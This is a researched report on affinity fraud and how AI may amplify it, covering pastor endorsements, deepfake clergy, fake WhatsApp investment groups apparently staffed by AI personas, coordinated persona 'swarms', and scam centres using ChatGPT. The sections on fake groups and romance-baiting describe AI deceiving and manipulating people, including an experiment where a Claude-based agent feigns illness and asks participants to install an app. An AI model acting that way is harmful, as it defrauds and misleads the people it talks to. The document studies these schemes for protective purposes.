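Other endorsers are less clearly innocent. In 2012 the SEC charged Ephren Taylor with running a Ponzi scheme that targeted church congregations and raised about $11 million. Ebony describes how Bishop Eddie Long introduced Taylor from the pulpit of New Birth, a megachurch near Atlanta, with the words "Everything he says is based on the word of God". Members had good reason to trust Long's judgement about scripture, and he was extending that judgement to investments. Thirteen of them later sued, saying that they had lost nearly $1 million and that Long knew about Taylor's questionable recommendations before the visit. According to Christianity Today, Long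 settled. The Christian Post's *Eddie Long's Church Warned in Advance of Million-Dollar Ponzi Scheme?* cites court documents about an advance warning, but a settlement leaves open how much he knew. Members can't tell from an endorsement whether the endorser ignored a warning or never received one.

### From personal ties to organisations

Blois and Ryan (2013), in *Affinity fraud and trust within financial markets*, argue that a fraudster can build up a "momentum of trust" to reach charities and companies, which ought to be harder to fool than a congregation because they have finance committees and auditors. They use the anthropologist Alan Fiske's distinction between relationships based on communal sharing and others, such as those based on rank or market prices. Trust formed in a community can carry over into a business relationship, especially if some people belong to both. For example,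 a woman who invested through her church might also sit on the board of a hospital charity and mention the investment there. Once the charity has invested, its name can reassure people who have never been to her church.

Like Perri and Brody, Blois and Ryan worked from published articles and the web, but a court record from the 1990s fits their argument well. In *United States v. Bennett* (1998), the Third Circuit describes how John Bennett asked individual donors to leave money with his Foundation for New Era Philanthropy for several months. He promised that a wealthy anonymous donor would match it and that the doubled sum would go to a charity of their choice. The anonymous donor did not exist, and Bennett paid the early donors' charities with later donors' money. He then also let non-profit organisations take part. He took in about $354 million over six years, and the loss was about $135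 million when the fraud came to light.

Bennett had answers ready for anyone who checked. He told prospective donors that New Era had a board of prominent people, which it didn't, and gave the US tax authority invented minutes of the board's meetings. The auditors became unwitting endorsers when they sent him a favourable letter. He also told several charities that they could phone Prudential Securities, a brokerage, to confirm that it held a government bond in their name. The bond was real, but Bennett had pledged it as security for a loan, so a charity could make a proper check, get a true answer and still lose its money. The judges don't trace which donors brought in which charities, so we can only guess how far personal ties helped the fraud reach these organisations.

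### Imitating a leader

AI could borrow authority by imitating a leader, serving as an institution's official assistant, or presenting itself as an authority. Of these, imitation is by far the best documented in actual fraud cases.

A scammer sent a man named Sergio an AI-generated video in which Jennifer LeClaire, a South Florida pastor with nearly 600,000 YouTube followers, appeared to speak to him personally. The scammer then asked him for money. Sergio followed LeClaire's morning prayer broadcasts, and he messaged her to insist that she had promised him a phone call and prophetic counselling. She had never heard of him. Miami Herald's *Scamming the faithful* reports that LeClaire tried to explain, but Sergio didn't believe her and threatened to call the police. According to a later Miami Herald article, he paid for the supposed counselling, though LeClaire never learned how much.

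The video was fuzzy, its grammar was poor, and one of LeClaire's followers remarked that she doesn't blink that much. LeClaire thinks Sergio may have missed the mistakes because English isn't his first language. He had also spent many mornings listening to her, though she didn't know he existed, and may have been hoping for a personal message from her.

Rafael Capó, a Catholic priest in Miami known for videos about faith and bodybuilding, told the newspaper that scammers had used AI to create a false profile of him and ask his followers to support a made-up ministry. He has received hundreds of messages from people, some of them young, who found fake accounts. VICE's *Deepfake AI Pastors Are Scamming Churchgoers* reports that Father Mike Schmitz, who has more than a million YouTube subscribers, has also had to warn his followers about fakes. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Impersonate U.S. Pastors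 to Scam Churchgoers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the fakes as requests for fraudulent donations. Security Management's *Troublesome Tithes* lists similar warnings from clergy in five American states and a megachurch in the Philippines. It also notes that many real pastors with large online followings ask for donations, so a request for money doesn't show that an account is fake.

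These scammers wanted donations and fees rather than investments, so their schemes are not affinity fraud in the strict sense. But the cases show that some people will obey a copy of a leader they trust. Recommending a fund would take no more technical skill than asking for a donation, but it might meet more resistance, since followers expect a priest to ask for donations and may not expect him to offer returns of 25% a year.

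Fraudsters often succeed without any of this technology. A woman in Grimes County, Texas, lost $23,000 after an email in her pastor's name asked her to buy gift cards for church volunteers (Graves, 2026, *Grimes County woman loses $23,000 after scammer impersonates her pastor via email*). A parishioner in Hanover, New Hampshire, lost $2,000 to a gift-card scammer posing as the rector (Ebrahimi, 2026, *Phishing scam costs parishioner $2,000 in gift card fraud*). A language model may have written such messages, but a person could write one in five minutes. Christopher Benek, a Miami pastor who studies religion and technology, told the Miami Herald that he sees cloned clergy as the next version of the email scams that troubled churches in the early 2000s.

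The email scams also show that knowing a leader personally can protect people. Someone posing as the pastor of Grace Lutheran Church in North Carolina emailed its members and asked for two $200 Apple gift cards. One member replied and others phoned the pastor, and nobody lost money, according to WSOC TV's *Church members targeted in scam using pastor's name, gift card request* (2026). Members of a small church can ring their pastor and recognise the voice that answers. Sergio also reached the real LeClaire, but he had no earlier dealings with her to compare with the video, so he had to decide whether to believe her or the video. AI imitation probably increases the danger most for online followers like him, who know a leader's face and voice well but have no relationship with the leader.

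### Serving under an institution's name

An institution that adopts an AI assistant openly vouches for it, so nobody has to forge an endorsement. Religious institutions have already done this with robots. In 2017, a Lutheran church in Wittenberg, Germany, installed a robot that reads blessings in five languages, and in 2019, Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, introduced a robot preacher.

According to *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026), millions of people now use chatbots framed as spiritual guides or even as deities, and some confess their moral failings to them. Catholic.com launched an AI "priest" in 2024, but after a public backlash it removed the clerical title within two days. The Vatican has warned against putting artefacts in the place of God, and Pope Leo XIV has warned against relying on AI as an oracle.

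The AI priest drew authority from the website's name and from the chatbot's title. The title presented the chatbot as an authority in its own right. Any operator can simply give a persona such a title, whereas a real priest needs years of training and a bishop who will ordain him. The "professor" in the WhatsApp investment clubs relied on the same kind of claim. Removing the title corrects what users believe about the chatbot, but its answers may stay the same.

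A parish assistant would probably depend on several parties. The parish lends its name, a supplier may write the instructions and store the conversations, and another company may have trained the language model. Parishioners see only the parish. If a parishioner asks where to send money for the roof, she will assume that the priest approved the answer, but whoever controls the instructions decides which account the assistant names. The priest may never have seen those instructions. He would then be much like the leaders Perri and Brody describe, who vouch for something that someone else controls.

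Fraudsters could also exploit an assistant's stored conversations. Scriven (2026), in *Directories, scammers, and gift cards, oh my!*, warns Methodist congregations in the north-western United States that fraudsters pose as visitors to get member directories, which give them names and phone numbers. An assistant's records might also show who has just inherited a house or who is lonely.

A supplier's terms could make users responsible for their own financial decisions, as the bargaining agreement did for the footballers, even though the parish's name on the screen suggests that someone has checked. But all the AI frauds described above used imitation, so the risk from official assistants is still hypothetical.

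### Whether people accept a machine as a religious authority

An institution's members may not accept a machine that the institution endorses. The best-known experiments on this are Jackson and colleagues' studies of preachers, which predate ChatGPT's release. Participants heard a sermon from a robot or a human, or read one they believed an AI or a human had written.

| Setting | Participants | Credibility of the machine | Religious commitment |
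|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist temple, Kyoto | 398 | 3.12 out of 5, against 3.51 for the human | 68% donated, against 80% |
| Taoist temple, Singapore | 239 | 1.15 points lower than the human, out of 5 | Donations about a quarter smaller |
| Online survey of Christians | 274 | 4.40 out of 10, against 7.55 | 5.41 out of 10, against 6.41 |

In Kyoto, the researchers surveyed visitors leaving a sermon by Mindar, the temple's robot, or by a human priest in the next building. They gave each visitor 1,000 yen, about $8, and let them donate any part of it to the temple. The sermons differed, and so did the audiences from the start, since 39% of those who saw Mindar believed in God, compared with 62% of those who saw the priest. The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for beliefs and earlier gifts. It was large among people who found human preachers highly credible, but not clear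 among those who didn't.

The Singapore study avoided some of these problems by using the same sermon each day and randomly choosing the days on which the robot preached. But it lasted only two weeks, so one or two unusual days could have affected the result. The temple's own credibility was 0.80 points lower on the robot's days, which helped to explain the smaller donations. Evidently, a machine can also affect trust in the institution that uses it, so members may think less of a congregation that adopts an assistant.

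These results do not show that people are well protected against fraud. The scale included questions about whether the preacher believed its own sermon and was a good religious role model, and a machine will score badly on those almost by definition. People can doubt that a machine believes in anything and still rely on it for facts. In the online study, credibility fell by more than three points but commitment by only one. Most of the robot's audience in Kyoto still gave money to the temple. Mindar also recited a fixed sermon, whereas current chatbots can answer a worried person's questions.

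In two later surveys, in 2025, Zheng and colleagues asked 695 Americans how often they prayed, attended services and sought moral advice from AI chatbots. More observant people sought such advice more often. The correlations were moderate, at 0.31 and 0.33, so observance accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often people sought it. Age, education, income and politics did not explain the link.

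The main reason seems to be that religious people ask for moral advice more often, from friends and family as well as from machines. The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions explained a smaller part of the link. That part is less certain because, in the second survey, religious observance no longer clearly predicted this belief after adjustment for age, politics and other background factors. The surveys also measured the belief and the habit of asking at a single point in time, so they can't show which came first.

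These findings are compatible with Jackson and colleagues' results. Someone might think a robot makes a poor priest and still ask a chatbot whether to lend money to her brother. Neither team tested whether people would invest on a machine's recommendation, which is quite different from asking for advice about a brother. But a person who asks a machine for advice can be misled by the answer even if she never thinks of the machine as a leader. The link between observance and asking AI was stronger among people who had easy access to other advisers, so people were not simply turning to chatbots because they had no one else to ask. That is mildly reassuring, because someone who can also ask a priest and a sister has a chance to notice when the chatbot's answer differs from theirs.

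## How a scheme spreads through a community

A leader who believes in a fraud can recommend it to a whole congregation at once, but many schemes also spread from one acquaintance to the next. The best records of this come from two Ponzi schemes, one in Finland and one in Canada, that collapsed years before anyone could have used a chatbot to run them. Real friends did most of the recruiting in the Finnish scheme and much of it in the Canadian one, so an AI persona would have to replace those friends to recruit people in the same way.

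### Wincapita

Wincapita called itself an investment club and ran from autumn 2003 to March 2008. It claimed to make money by betting on horse races and later by trading euros against dollars, but no trading ever took place. More than 10,000 people, about 0.2% of Finland's population, joined and paid in over €100 million. Rantala (2016), in *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?*, reconstructed the scheme from some 53,000 pages of police documents, including interviews with more than 3,000 investors.

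People could join Wincapita only if an existing member, called a sponsor, invited them. The club's rules required sponsors to know their recruits personally and banned members from writing about the club on websites or in mass emails. Members also needed permission to hold a meeting about it, and only 11% of the investors whom the police questioned had ever attended one. Almost everyone heard about Wincapita from a friend, relative, colleague, neighbour or other acquaintance.

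Sponsors earned €200 in virtual money for each recruit, plus 20% of the recruit's supposed profits. Investors had to wait six months before they could withdraw their money, along with profits of several hundred percent. The median sponsor had joined seven months before the person he invited, so he usually had time to see his own investment grow before recruiting. Only 26.5% of investors ever took money out, and the rest saw their profits only as a number on a website.

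Hannu Kailajärvi, a computer programmer with no background in finance, ran the club. Other people helped with the website, but the police investigation indicated that only he knew the whole truth. He answered emails under invented names so that members would think the club had many employees. He also set up shell companies in Wyoming and Panama, which supplied documents to show investors, and gave members an application that displayed the real exchange rate with unexplained "signal markers". A language model could now write those emails at any hour, though the scheme seems to have worked well enough without one.

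Although the scheme's staff were fake, the friends who told investors about it were real. Rantala suggests that instead of deciding whether to trust the scheme, some investors answered the easier question of whether to trust the person telling them about it. About 26% of investors joined in 2008, in the scheme's last two months or so, even though a television report in September 2007 had suggested that it might be a Ponzi scheme.

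Every invitation to Wincapita relied on existing trust, and some of the busiest sponsors were active in religious communities. The scheme was not an affinity fraud in the strict sense, because it spread across nearly all of Finland and didn't target any one group.

### The members who recruited most of the others

Rantala could place 5,523 investors in the network of sponsors and recruits. About three-quarters of them recruited nobody. The rest divide up as follows.

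| People recruited | Number of sponsors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 650 |
| 2 to 4 | 498 |
| 5 to 10 | 179 |
| 11 to 20 | 64 |
| 21 to 40 | 26 |
| More than 40 | 8 |

The median sponsor recruited two people, the average was 3.7, and the most active one recruited 120. Based on these numbers, the 277 sponsors with five or more recruits made up 5% of the investors but brought in between 48% and 69% of all recruits.

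Many of these people had jobs that put them in touch with a lot of others every day, such as sales representatives and company managers, but they were not necessarily leaders. Sponsors with at least ten recruits had an average income of about €113,000, compared with €46,000 among investors who recruited nobody. Rantala (2019), the published version of the study, adds that people invested more when their sponsor was older, better educated or richer than they were.

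The number of recruits per sponsor roughly follows a power law. This means that the share of sponsors with k recruits, P(k), is proportional to k raised to a negative power:

P(k) ∝ k^(−γ)

For Wincapita, Rantala estimated γ (gamma) at 2.38 among sponsors with at least five recruits. Doubling k divides the share by 2^2.38, or about 5.2. So for every 52 sponsors with exactly ten recruits, we would expect about ten with 20 and two with 40. Very active sponsors are rare under a power law, but far less rare than if chance alone decided who recruited whom. The number of recruits per sponsor would then follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance that any of the 1,425 sponsors had more than 20 recruits would be less than one in a million, whereas 34 of them actually did.

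The exact curve is less certain than the general pattern. In Rantala's statistical test, the data were compatible with a power law, but other skewed curves might fit the data on 277 sponsors just as well. The police may also have sought out the most active sponsors. When Rantala counted only investors who had contacted the police themselves, the pattern remained but was less extreme, with γ at 3.34.

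To see what difference these sponsors made, he took the 4,774 investors whom he could trace back to Kailajärvi through an unbroken chain of sponsors, and simulated thousands of networks of the same size. The simulated networks had the same share of sponsors and the same average number of recruits per sponsor, but the number of recruits per sponsor followed a Poisson distribution. Each step in the table is one invitation, so someone invited by one of Kailajärvi's recruits is two steps away from him.

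| | Real network | Average random network |
|---|---|---|
| Steps needed to reach everyone | 15 | 161 |
| Investors within 5 steps of the founder | 764 | 58 |
| Investors within 10 steps | 4,177 | 136 |
| Highest affordable payment per step, as a share of each investment | 12.5% | 2.4% |

The last row assumes that everyone invests the same amount once and stays in. Its results follow largely from the first row, since a scheme that reaches everyone in 15 steps makes far fewer rounds of payments than one that takes 161.

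The real and random networks differ in where the busiest sponsors were, as well as in the number of recruits per sponsor, which Rantala describes as the only difference. Everyone except the founder has exactly one sponsor, so in both kinds of network the average investor recruits about one other person. In the random networks, this average was the same at every step away from the founder, so each step tended to add about as many people as the one before. In Wincapita, the investors closest to Kailajärvi recruited an average of 1.58 people each, while those furthest away recruited 0.32. The scheme therefore grew quickly at first and slowed later, perhaps because the latecomers' friends had already joined.

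Some of the gap between 15 and 161 steps must exist because the busiest sponsors joined early. They probably did so because someone who knows hundreds of people is likely to hear of a scheme before someone who knows ten. The median investor was eight steps from Kailajärvi. At seven months a step, the scheme would take 56 months to reach that investor, which is about as long as it lasted.

A fraudster who wants to copy this needs only a few well-connected members to believe in the investment. A community can therefore be in danger even if most of its members would never recommend an investment to anyone.

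### Eron Mortgage

Between 1993 and 1997, Eron Mortgage, a company in British Columbia, offered investors a share in loans for property developments. Its principals, Brian Slobogian and Frank Biller, guaranteed returns of 18% to 24% a year when bank deposits paid about 6%. For the *Eron Mortgage Study* (Boyd, 2005), researchers sent questionnaires to 2,285 of the roughly 2,800 investors, received 559 usable replies, and interviewed 180 investors by telephone. The average loss was about C$58,000, which would come to around C$160 million for all 2,800.

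Most investors first heard about Eron from family or close friends, while others heard from brokers, seminars or advertisements. Boyd asked investors what had convinced them that the business was legitimate. The most important reason was that other people were getting good returns, followed by the number of people who had already invested, and then the involvement of family and close friends.

Professionals helped to spread the fraud both by selling it and by investing in it. Boyd describes brokers who were longtime friends of their clients and spoke of Eron as a safe investment. He leaves open whether they knew they were exploiting those friendships. One woman whose family lost $250,000 said the victims included doctors, lawyers and accountants, "people who were far better educated than us". Anyone who knew that a local accountant had put his own money into Eron could easily have assumed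 that he had looked at its accounts.

Many investors checked something before they paid, but usually not the things that mattered most. About 55% read a prospectus for the property. This may not have been truthful, and it wasn't the detailed financial document that securities law requires. A little over 40% spoke to other investors or visited Eron's offices. Only 13% looked at audited statements of the properties' value, 11% took independent professional advice, 7% visited the properties and 6% contacted a regulator.

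The most common checks relied on Eron itself or on other people who believed in it. Another investor could truthfully say that the interest arrived every month, and the office could look like any other office. Outside checks could fail too. One man consulted the Better Business Bureau, which keeps records of complaints about companies, and then a lawyer, and neither raised any objection. The most useful check would probably have been on the backgrounds of Slobogian and Biller, who had both been bankrupt and had a string of failed businesses, but only 2% of investors looked into them.

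This doesn't show that due diligence (checking an investment before paying for it) is useless. Boyd surveyed people who invested, so anyone who visited a property, saw an empty field and kept their money is missing from the results. Rantala's study has the same gap, because the police had no reason to interview people who turned down an invitation to Wincapita. The Eron investors were also remembering decisions from around a decade earlier, and fewer than a third of those who received the questionnaire returned a usable reply.

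Boyd found that people who joined Eron by 1995 lost about $115,000 on average, compared with less than $50,000 for those who joined in 1997. This goes against the common belief that early investors in a Ponzi scheme do well. The early investors saw regular payments and kept adding money. Only 4% of all investors tried to withdraw simply because they had met their goals or their loan had reached its term. As a result, the people who could tell their friends about the longest record of payments also had the most money at risk.

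### When social ties protect investors

At the time of the study, British Columbia allowed private companies to sell investments to close friends and relatives without giving them the usual disclosure document, apparently on the assumption that these buyers were already safer than strangers. Boyd saw no compelling evidence for this assumption, and his results suggest it was optimistic.

However, Baker and Faulkner's *Diffusion of Fraud* (2003) found that investors in an oil and gas company that mixed real business with fraud were less likely to lose their money if they had invested through existing social ties.

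The difference may depend on what the friend knows. Someone with a friend inside an oil company might hear that a well is dry before other investors do. A Wincapita member's friends couldn't have warned him in this way, because only Kailajärvi knew that the trading was invented. A friend who knows the truth doesn't help if he is the one stealing. At Kenya's Nyaga brokerage, agents stole from clients of their own ethnic group. Social ties protect an investor when the other person has real information and is willing to share it, but most of the friends who recommended Wincapita and Eron were relying only on the payments they had received.

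### What several endorsements are worth

It is usually reasonable to believe five people more readily than one. Suppose a woman initially thinks an investment has a 20% chance of being honest, or odds of 1 to 4. A friend then recommends it. If friends are twice as likely to recommend an honest investment as a fraudulent one, the recommendation doubles her odds to 2 to 4, or a 33% chance.

If five friends recommend it, and each has judged it independently, the odds double five times. They are then 32 times what they were, or 32 to 4, which is an 89% chance. That is above the 83% needed in the earlier example of a $1,000 investment, so on those terms she should accept.

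But if one operator controls all five "friends", their endorsements together are no stronger evidence than one. Once he has decided to recommend the investment, he would write the other four messages whether or not it was honest. The chance that it is honest is then no higher than 33%. If he would recommend anything he was selling, the five messages give her no evidence and the chance stays at 20%. But if she takes the "friends" for five separate people, she will still believe it is 89%.

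People seem to partly discount agreement among several sources when they know the sources are connected. In *Information Utility and the Multiple Source Effect* (1987), the psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty found that several people persuaded an audience better than one person presenting the same arguments, but lost much of this advantage when the audience believed they had worked together as a committee. A fraudster who invents a crowd therefore has to hide the connection between its members.

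Recommendations from real friends can also be less independent than they look. Five members of Wincapita might recommend it in good faith, but all five would be relying on the same website, which Kailajärvi controlled. Some would also have received payments, but punctual payments are poor evidence that an investment is honest. The five recommendations would be much stronger evidence if one friend had checked the company's licence, another had spoken to its bank and a third had asked for audited accounts.

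### Investment groups with fake members

Kailajärvi invented Wincapita's employees. In some more recent cases, fraudsters have allegedly invented the other investors too.

The most detailed allegations concern the WhatsApp investment clubs with a "professor" and an "assistant". In December 2025 the SEC (2025) charged four such clubs and three supposed crypto trading platforms, including Morocoin, with taking at least $14 million from American investors over about a year. According to The Record's *SEC sues crypto firms for defrauding investors out of $14 million*, fictitious group members shared doctored screenshots of successful trades. One Morocoin investor sent more than $1 million in seven payments to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

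The SEC's *Group Chats as a Gateway to Investment Scams* describes how some investors found the clubs through deepfake videos of well-known financial professionals. But the SEC's announcement and its warning to investors do not allege that AI posed as any of the clubs' members.

The SEC brought two similar lawsuits in September 2026, against the platforms Cryptoaiml and TSAI Pro. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that hundreds of investors lost more than $15 million in total. Chat participants who claimed to be fellow investors posted about big gains and encouraged others to invest. These are allegations too, and the lawsuits name no individual defendants.

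An older WhatsApp case, about a platform called NanoBit, has reached a default judgment. The SEC announced that a federal court in New York had ruled against four entities and two individuals in June 2026. The defendants didn't contest the case, so no trial tested the evidence. The accusation was that people had posed as financial professionals in the groups, which doesn't require AI.

Check Point, a security company, claims that AI personas have filled a whole group. Its researchers followed an operation called OPCOPRO, which began inviting people to WhatsApp groups by text message in October 2025. The group they describe had about 90 members, who spoke fluent Hebrew. Two "experts" with AI-generated profile pictures posted market analysis every day, while the other members asked helpful questions, reported profits and never disagreed. Some also sent victims private encouragement. After several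 weeks, the organisers invited victims to install a trading app, upload identity documents and deposit money.

Check Point has good evidence that the group was fake. The members' phone numbers were unreachable internet numbers, caller databases linked them to unrelated people, and the group reported buying one share at a price the share never reached that day. The evidence that a language model wrote the conversation is weaker. Check Point cites similarities in the messages' structure, timing and tone, but workers copying from a shared script would produce the same similarities. Its report states as fact in some places that the members were bots, but elsewhere presents the use of language models as an assessment. Check Point also sells a product that it says can detect such apps. Its description of the operation doesn't give the number of victims or their total losses.

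Fraudsters use language models in related scams. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts connected to an operation in Poipet, Cambodia, which had used ChatGPT for romance fraud and fake investments. Someone has probably used the same tools to play the members of an investment group. But a group of people with scripts can do this too, and it is clearly profitable. CNA's *At least S$3.6 million lost in investment scams involving chat groups* (2026) reports that in about a month, people in Singapore lost at least that amount to scams that advertised free investment lessons and then drew respondents into WhatsApp groups.

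Whether a script or a model wrote the messages may not matter much to a potential victim, but it matters more for how common these groups become. A few employees would have to do a lot of work to play ninety convincing members who answer questions in Hebrew and remember last week's conversation, and running the same group in Finnish would require new employees. A language model removes most of that work.

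### Coordinated AI personas

Researchers have started to call large groups of such personas "swarms". In the Science article *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn about AI agents that keep stable identities, remember past conversations and work towards a shared goal while each writes in its own way. The agents could join a community, learn which messages work and make an opinion look popular when hardly anyone holds it. The article is mainly about politics. It is a forecast and a call for safeguards, and it doesn't measure how much a swarm changes people's minds.

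Political swarms and investment groups would both rely on people mistaking one operator for many people. Identical messages often exposed older networks of fake accounts. Agents that vary their wording would remove this clue, along with the similar tone that Check Point noticed. An investor could then have a long private conversation with each of five members and become more convinced that they were five different people.

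Several AI agents may influence a person more than one agent does. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), Song, Tan and colleagues had people discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several, while keeping the content of the conversation the same. Those who talked to several agents felt more social pressure and moved further towards the agents' position.

The participants knew they were talking to AI and had no reason to think the agents had separate experiences to report. The extra agents should therefore have added nothing to the argument, but they still had an effect. A crowd that people believe to be human might have a larger effect, since its members would also seem to bring separate evidence. However, the experiment measured opinions immediately after one conversation, and participants risked nothing by changing them. As with the Reddit posts and the policy messages, the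 results don't show that people would transfer money.

The experiment also surrounded one person with agents, which resembles what Check Point describes but not a real community. Most members of a congregation's chat group know each other, so a few new AI accounts would have to compete with people whose opinions the others have trusted for years. The Zurich researchers' AI accounts passed as ordinary participants on Reddit, but hardly anyone there expects to know the other users.

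### Whether fake members can replace real friends

The Eron survey suggests that fake members can reproduce much of what persuaded people to trust Eron. The two most important reasons investors gave were that others were getting good returns and that many people had already invested, and fraudsters can invent both. Only the third reason, the involvement of family and close friends, required someone the investor already knew.

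Fake members also save organisers money. A Ponzi scheme has to pay out real money to create a satisfied investor, whereas a screenshot is enough to make a fake investor look satisfied. The organisers of the alleged WhatsApp clubs showed victims invented profits and then demanded fees from anyone who tried to withdraw them, so they could keep nearly all the money that came in.

But real friends are better at finding new victims than fake members are. Wincapita's members brought in thousands of people, so Kailajärvi needed no advertising, and he could pay his sponsors largely in virtual money. Fake members have no relatives or colleagues to invite, so the operators of fake groups have to attract strangers through advertisements or text messages. Many of those strangers will ignore the message or leave when someone asks for money.

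A friend's recommendation also draws on years of experience. A woman who has borrowed her neighbour's car and left her children with him knows a lot about whether he would cheat her, even if she doesn't know how well he judges investments. She can also see his new kitchen for herself. An AI persona can claim to be older and richer than she is, as the sponsors whose recruits invested most in Wincapita were, but she can't check. It would have to earn her trust by talking to her every day for months.

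How well fake members work will depend on the community. In a village church where everyone has met, people will ask questions about an account that nobody recognises. In a diaspora group with 5,000 members in four countries, people are used to taking advice about visas and landlords from strangers. Unless the platform can verify that each account belongs to a different person, thirty fake members could easily pass for relatives of other members.

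A fraudster could use fake members to convince a few real people, then rely on those people to tell their friends. The friends would hear about the investment from someone they trust, who would sincerely describe a busy group of successful investors. An early victim who knew as many people as Wincapita's most active sponsor could bring in another 120. None of the cases from 2025 and 2026 clearly shows this happening, but their organisers had good reason to welcome it, and lawsuits about fake trading platforms don't usually record which victims told their friends.

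## How long relationships turn trust into compliance

An AI persona with no friends in a group can still try to win over its members one at a time, by talking to each every day. Romance-baiting gangs have done this to strangers for years, and their methods show how a friendship can lead to a payment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, then tested in an experiment whether an AI could build the same kind of trust.

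### From attention to a request

Scam workers begin by asking targets about their job, family, daily routine and investing experience. They drop anyone who has little money, rarely replies or keeps voicing doubts, so the people who remain are more likely than average to be lonely, trusting and well off.

The worker then writes to the target every day for weeks or months, claims to share the target's interests, and asks about things the target mentioned earlier. Remembering the date of someone's operation is usually a sign that a new friend cares, but a scam worker can look it up in the chat history. The worker also confides in the target, often with an invented story of loss. Many people respond by confiding something themselves, and someone who has told a friend things nobody else knows will be reluctant to think badly of that friend.

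Requests start early, and at first the target loses nothing by following them. The playbook that Gressel and colleagues studied turns concern into small instructions, such as telling the target to put the phone down and eat properly. Each looks like kindness, and a person who follows them gets used to doing what the friend asks.

One victim said, "I fell into the trap gradually." The victim had refused for a long time to invest. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for any discomfort, and then asked for help managing his own account, saying the victim could decide how much to invest. He also described the future they would share once they lived near each other.

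Once a victim pays in, the fake investment platform displays profits, and the scammers often allow a small withdrawal of real money. This reassures the victim, as punctual payments do in a Ponzi scheme. The scammers then make larger and more urgent requests, and demand that anyone trying to withdraw a large amount first pay invented fees.

This account comes from scam workers, a playbook and a few victims, so it shows what scammers do and what they believe works. Nobody has measured how much each part of the method contributes to getting victims to pay. For example, a lonely person who had passed the gang's screening might have paid after a week of ordinary conversation, even if the scammer had never faked grief.

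### How personal trust differs from group-based trust

Unlike group-based trust, personal trust belongs to one relationship, so a romance-baiting gang has to start again with each victim. This trust rests on past behaviour, but two months of friendly messages reveal little about how someone behaves with money, even if they seem more solid evidence than a greeting or a shared accent. They can even be a bad sign. Suppose 90 of every 100 new online acquaintances are honest, and 18 of those 90 write every day. Nine of the ten fraudsters also write every day, because it is their job. Only 18 of the 27 daily writers (67%) are then honest, compared with 90% of all new acquaintances, yet the target probably trusts the daily writers most.

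These numbers are invented, but the reasoning depends only on fraudsters being more attentive than honest people. Daily attention was once a better sign of honesty, because one person could give it to only a few others. Scam centres now use forced labour and software to give it to many more.

### How scam centres divide the work

Gressel and colleagues divide romance-baiting into first contact ("Hook"), trust-building ("Line") and taking the money ("Sinker"). In one Myanmar division with about 300 staff, 87% (about 260 people) worked on the first two stages. The other 40 or so took the money, laundered it, managed the others and ran the technology. The researchers' abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, but it comes from this one division, and others may be organised differently.

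Low-level workers hand the victim over to a senior specialist once the relationship is secure. The paper attributes this account to all 145 insiders in one place and to 127 in another, so it is at least common. The victim often doesn't know about the handover. The specialist benefits from the trust the first worker earned because the victim trusts the character, regardless of who is typing. An AI could take over some of the typing in the same way.

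Of the 145 insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of trafficking, and 30 had more senior or specialised roles. The researchers found many of the insiders through charities and survivor networks, so people who got out are probably overrepresented. The low-level workers may also have known little about the business beyond their own jobs.

In 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, every insider said the scam operations used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to translate, to improve their wording, and to draft replies based on a victim's earlier messages. None of the insiders described a scam centre that had fully automated trust-building. They said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to AI models.

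ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes how traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who is from southern India, to a scam centre in Myanmar. There he pretended to be a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and had four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once, while supervisors walked among the desks with electric batons.

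Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month. He can't have built a relationship with most of them. Even if he took on a hundred new people every four days, he would get through only about 750, so the great majority probably received little more than a greeting.

The software he used incorporated American AI models. C4ADS (2026), a security non-profit that worked with the Associated Press, examined the source code of two sets of tools that scammers used. One handles conversations on 15 messaging platforms, generates automatic replies, keeps track of targets and passes them from one scammer to another. The other translates over 100 languages and includes a chatbot that can play a character with specialist knowledge. Another program analyses how targets' emotions change during a conversation. C4ADS thinks supervisors used it to check whether workers met their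 quotas.

Source code shows what a program can do, but not how often scammers used each feature. According to The Journal's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*, the software also has legitimate uses, and scammers who bought it took in tens of millions of dollars. That total doesn't show how much of the money came from using AI, because the scammers might have taken much of it without AI. The rest of the evidence is broad. DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) lists tens of thousands of leaked files and interviews with 58 victims and about three dozen current and former scammers.

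OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more automated operation, probably in Cambodia, which targeted young Indonesian men. Advertisements for a dating service led them to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot sent them to Telegram, a messaging app, where human workers used ChatGPT and automated software to continue the conversation. After building trust, the receptionist character introduced a "mentor", who pressed the men to complete "tasks", each with a larger payment than the last. Finally, the scammers demanded one big payment, which they called the "kill", and then blocked the victim.

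This handover was open, unlike those in the Myanmar centres. The men knew they were now talking to someone else, but a person they liked had introduced him, much as a friend or pastor introduces an affinity fraudster. The scammers' messages suggest they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these figures and attributes much of the operation's reach to the targeted advertisements.

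### The seven-day experiment

To find out whether an AI could build trust by itself, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from Gressel's university and related networks. They told the volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that they would chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was human, and the other was an AI built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with software that tracked earlier conversations and made its texting look human.

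Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scam playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic. On the fourth day, the AI pretended to be ill to win sympathy. On the seventh, each partner asked the participant to install an app. Participants then rated their trust in each partner before learning that one was an AI. The analysis covers 22 people.

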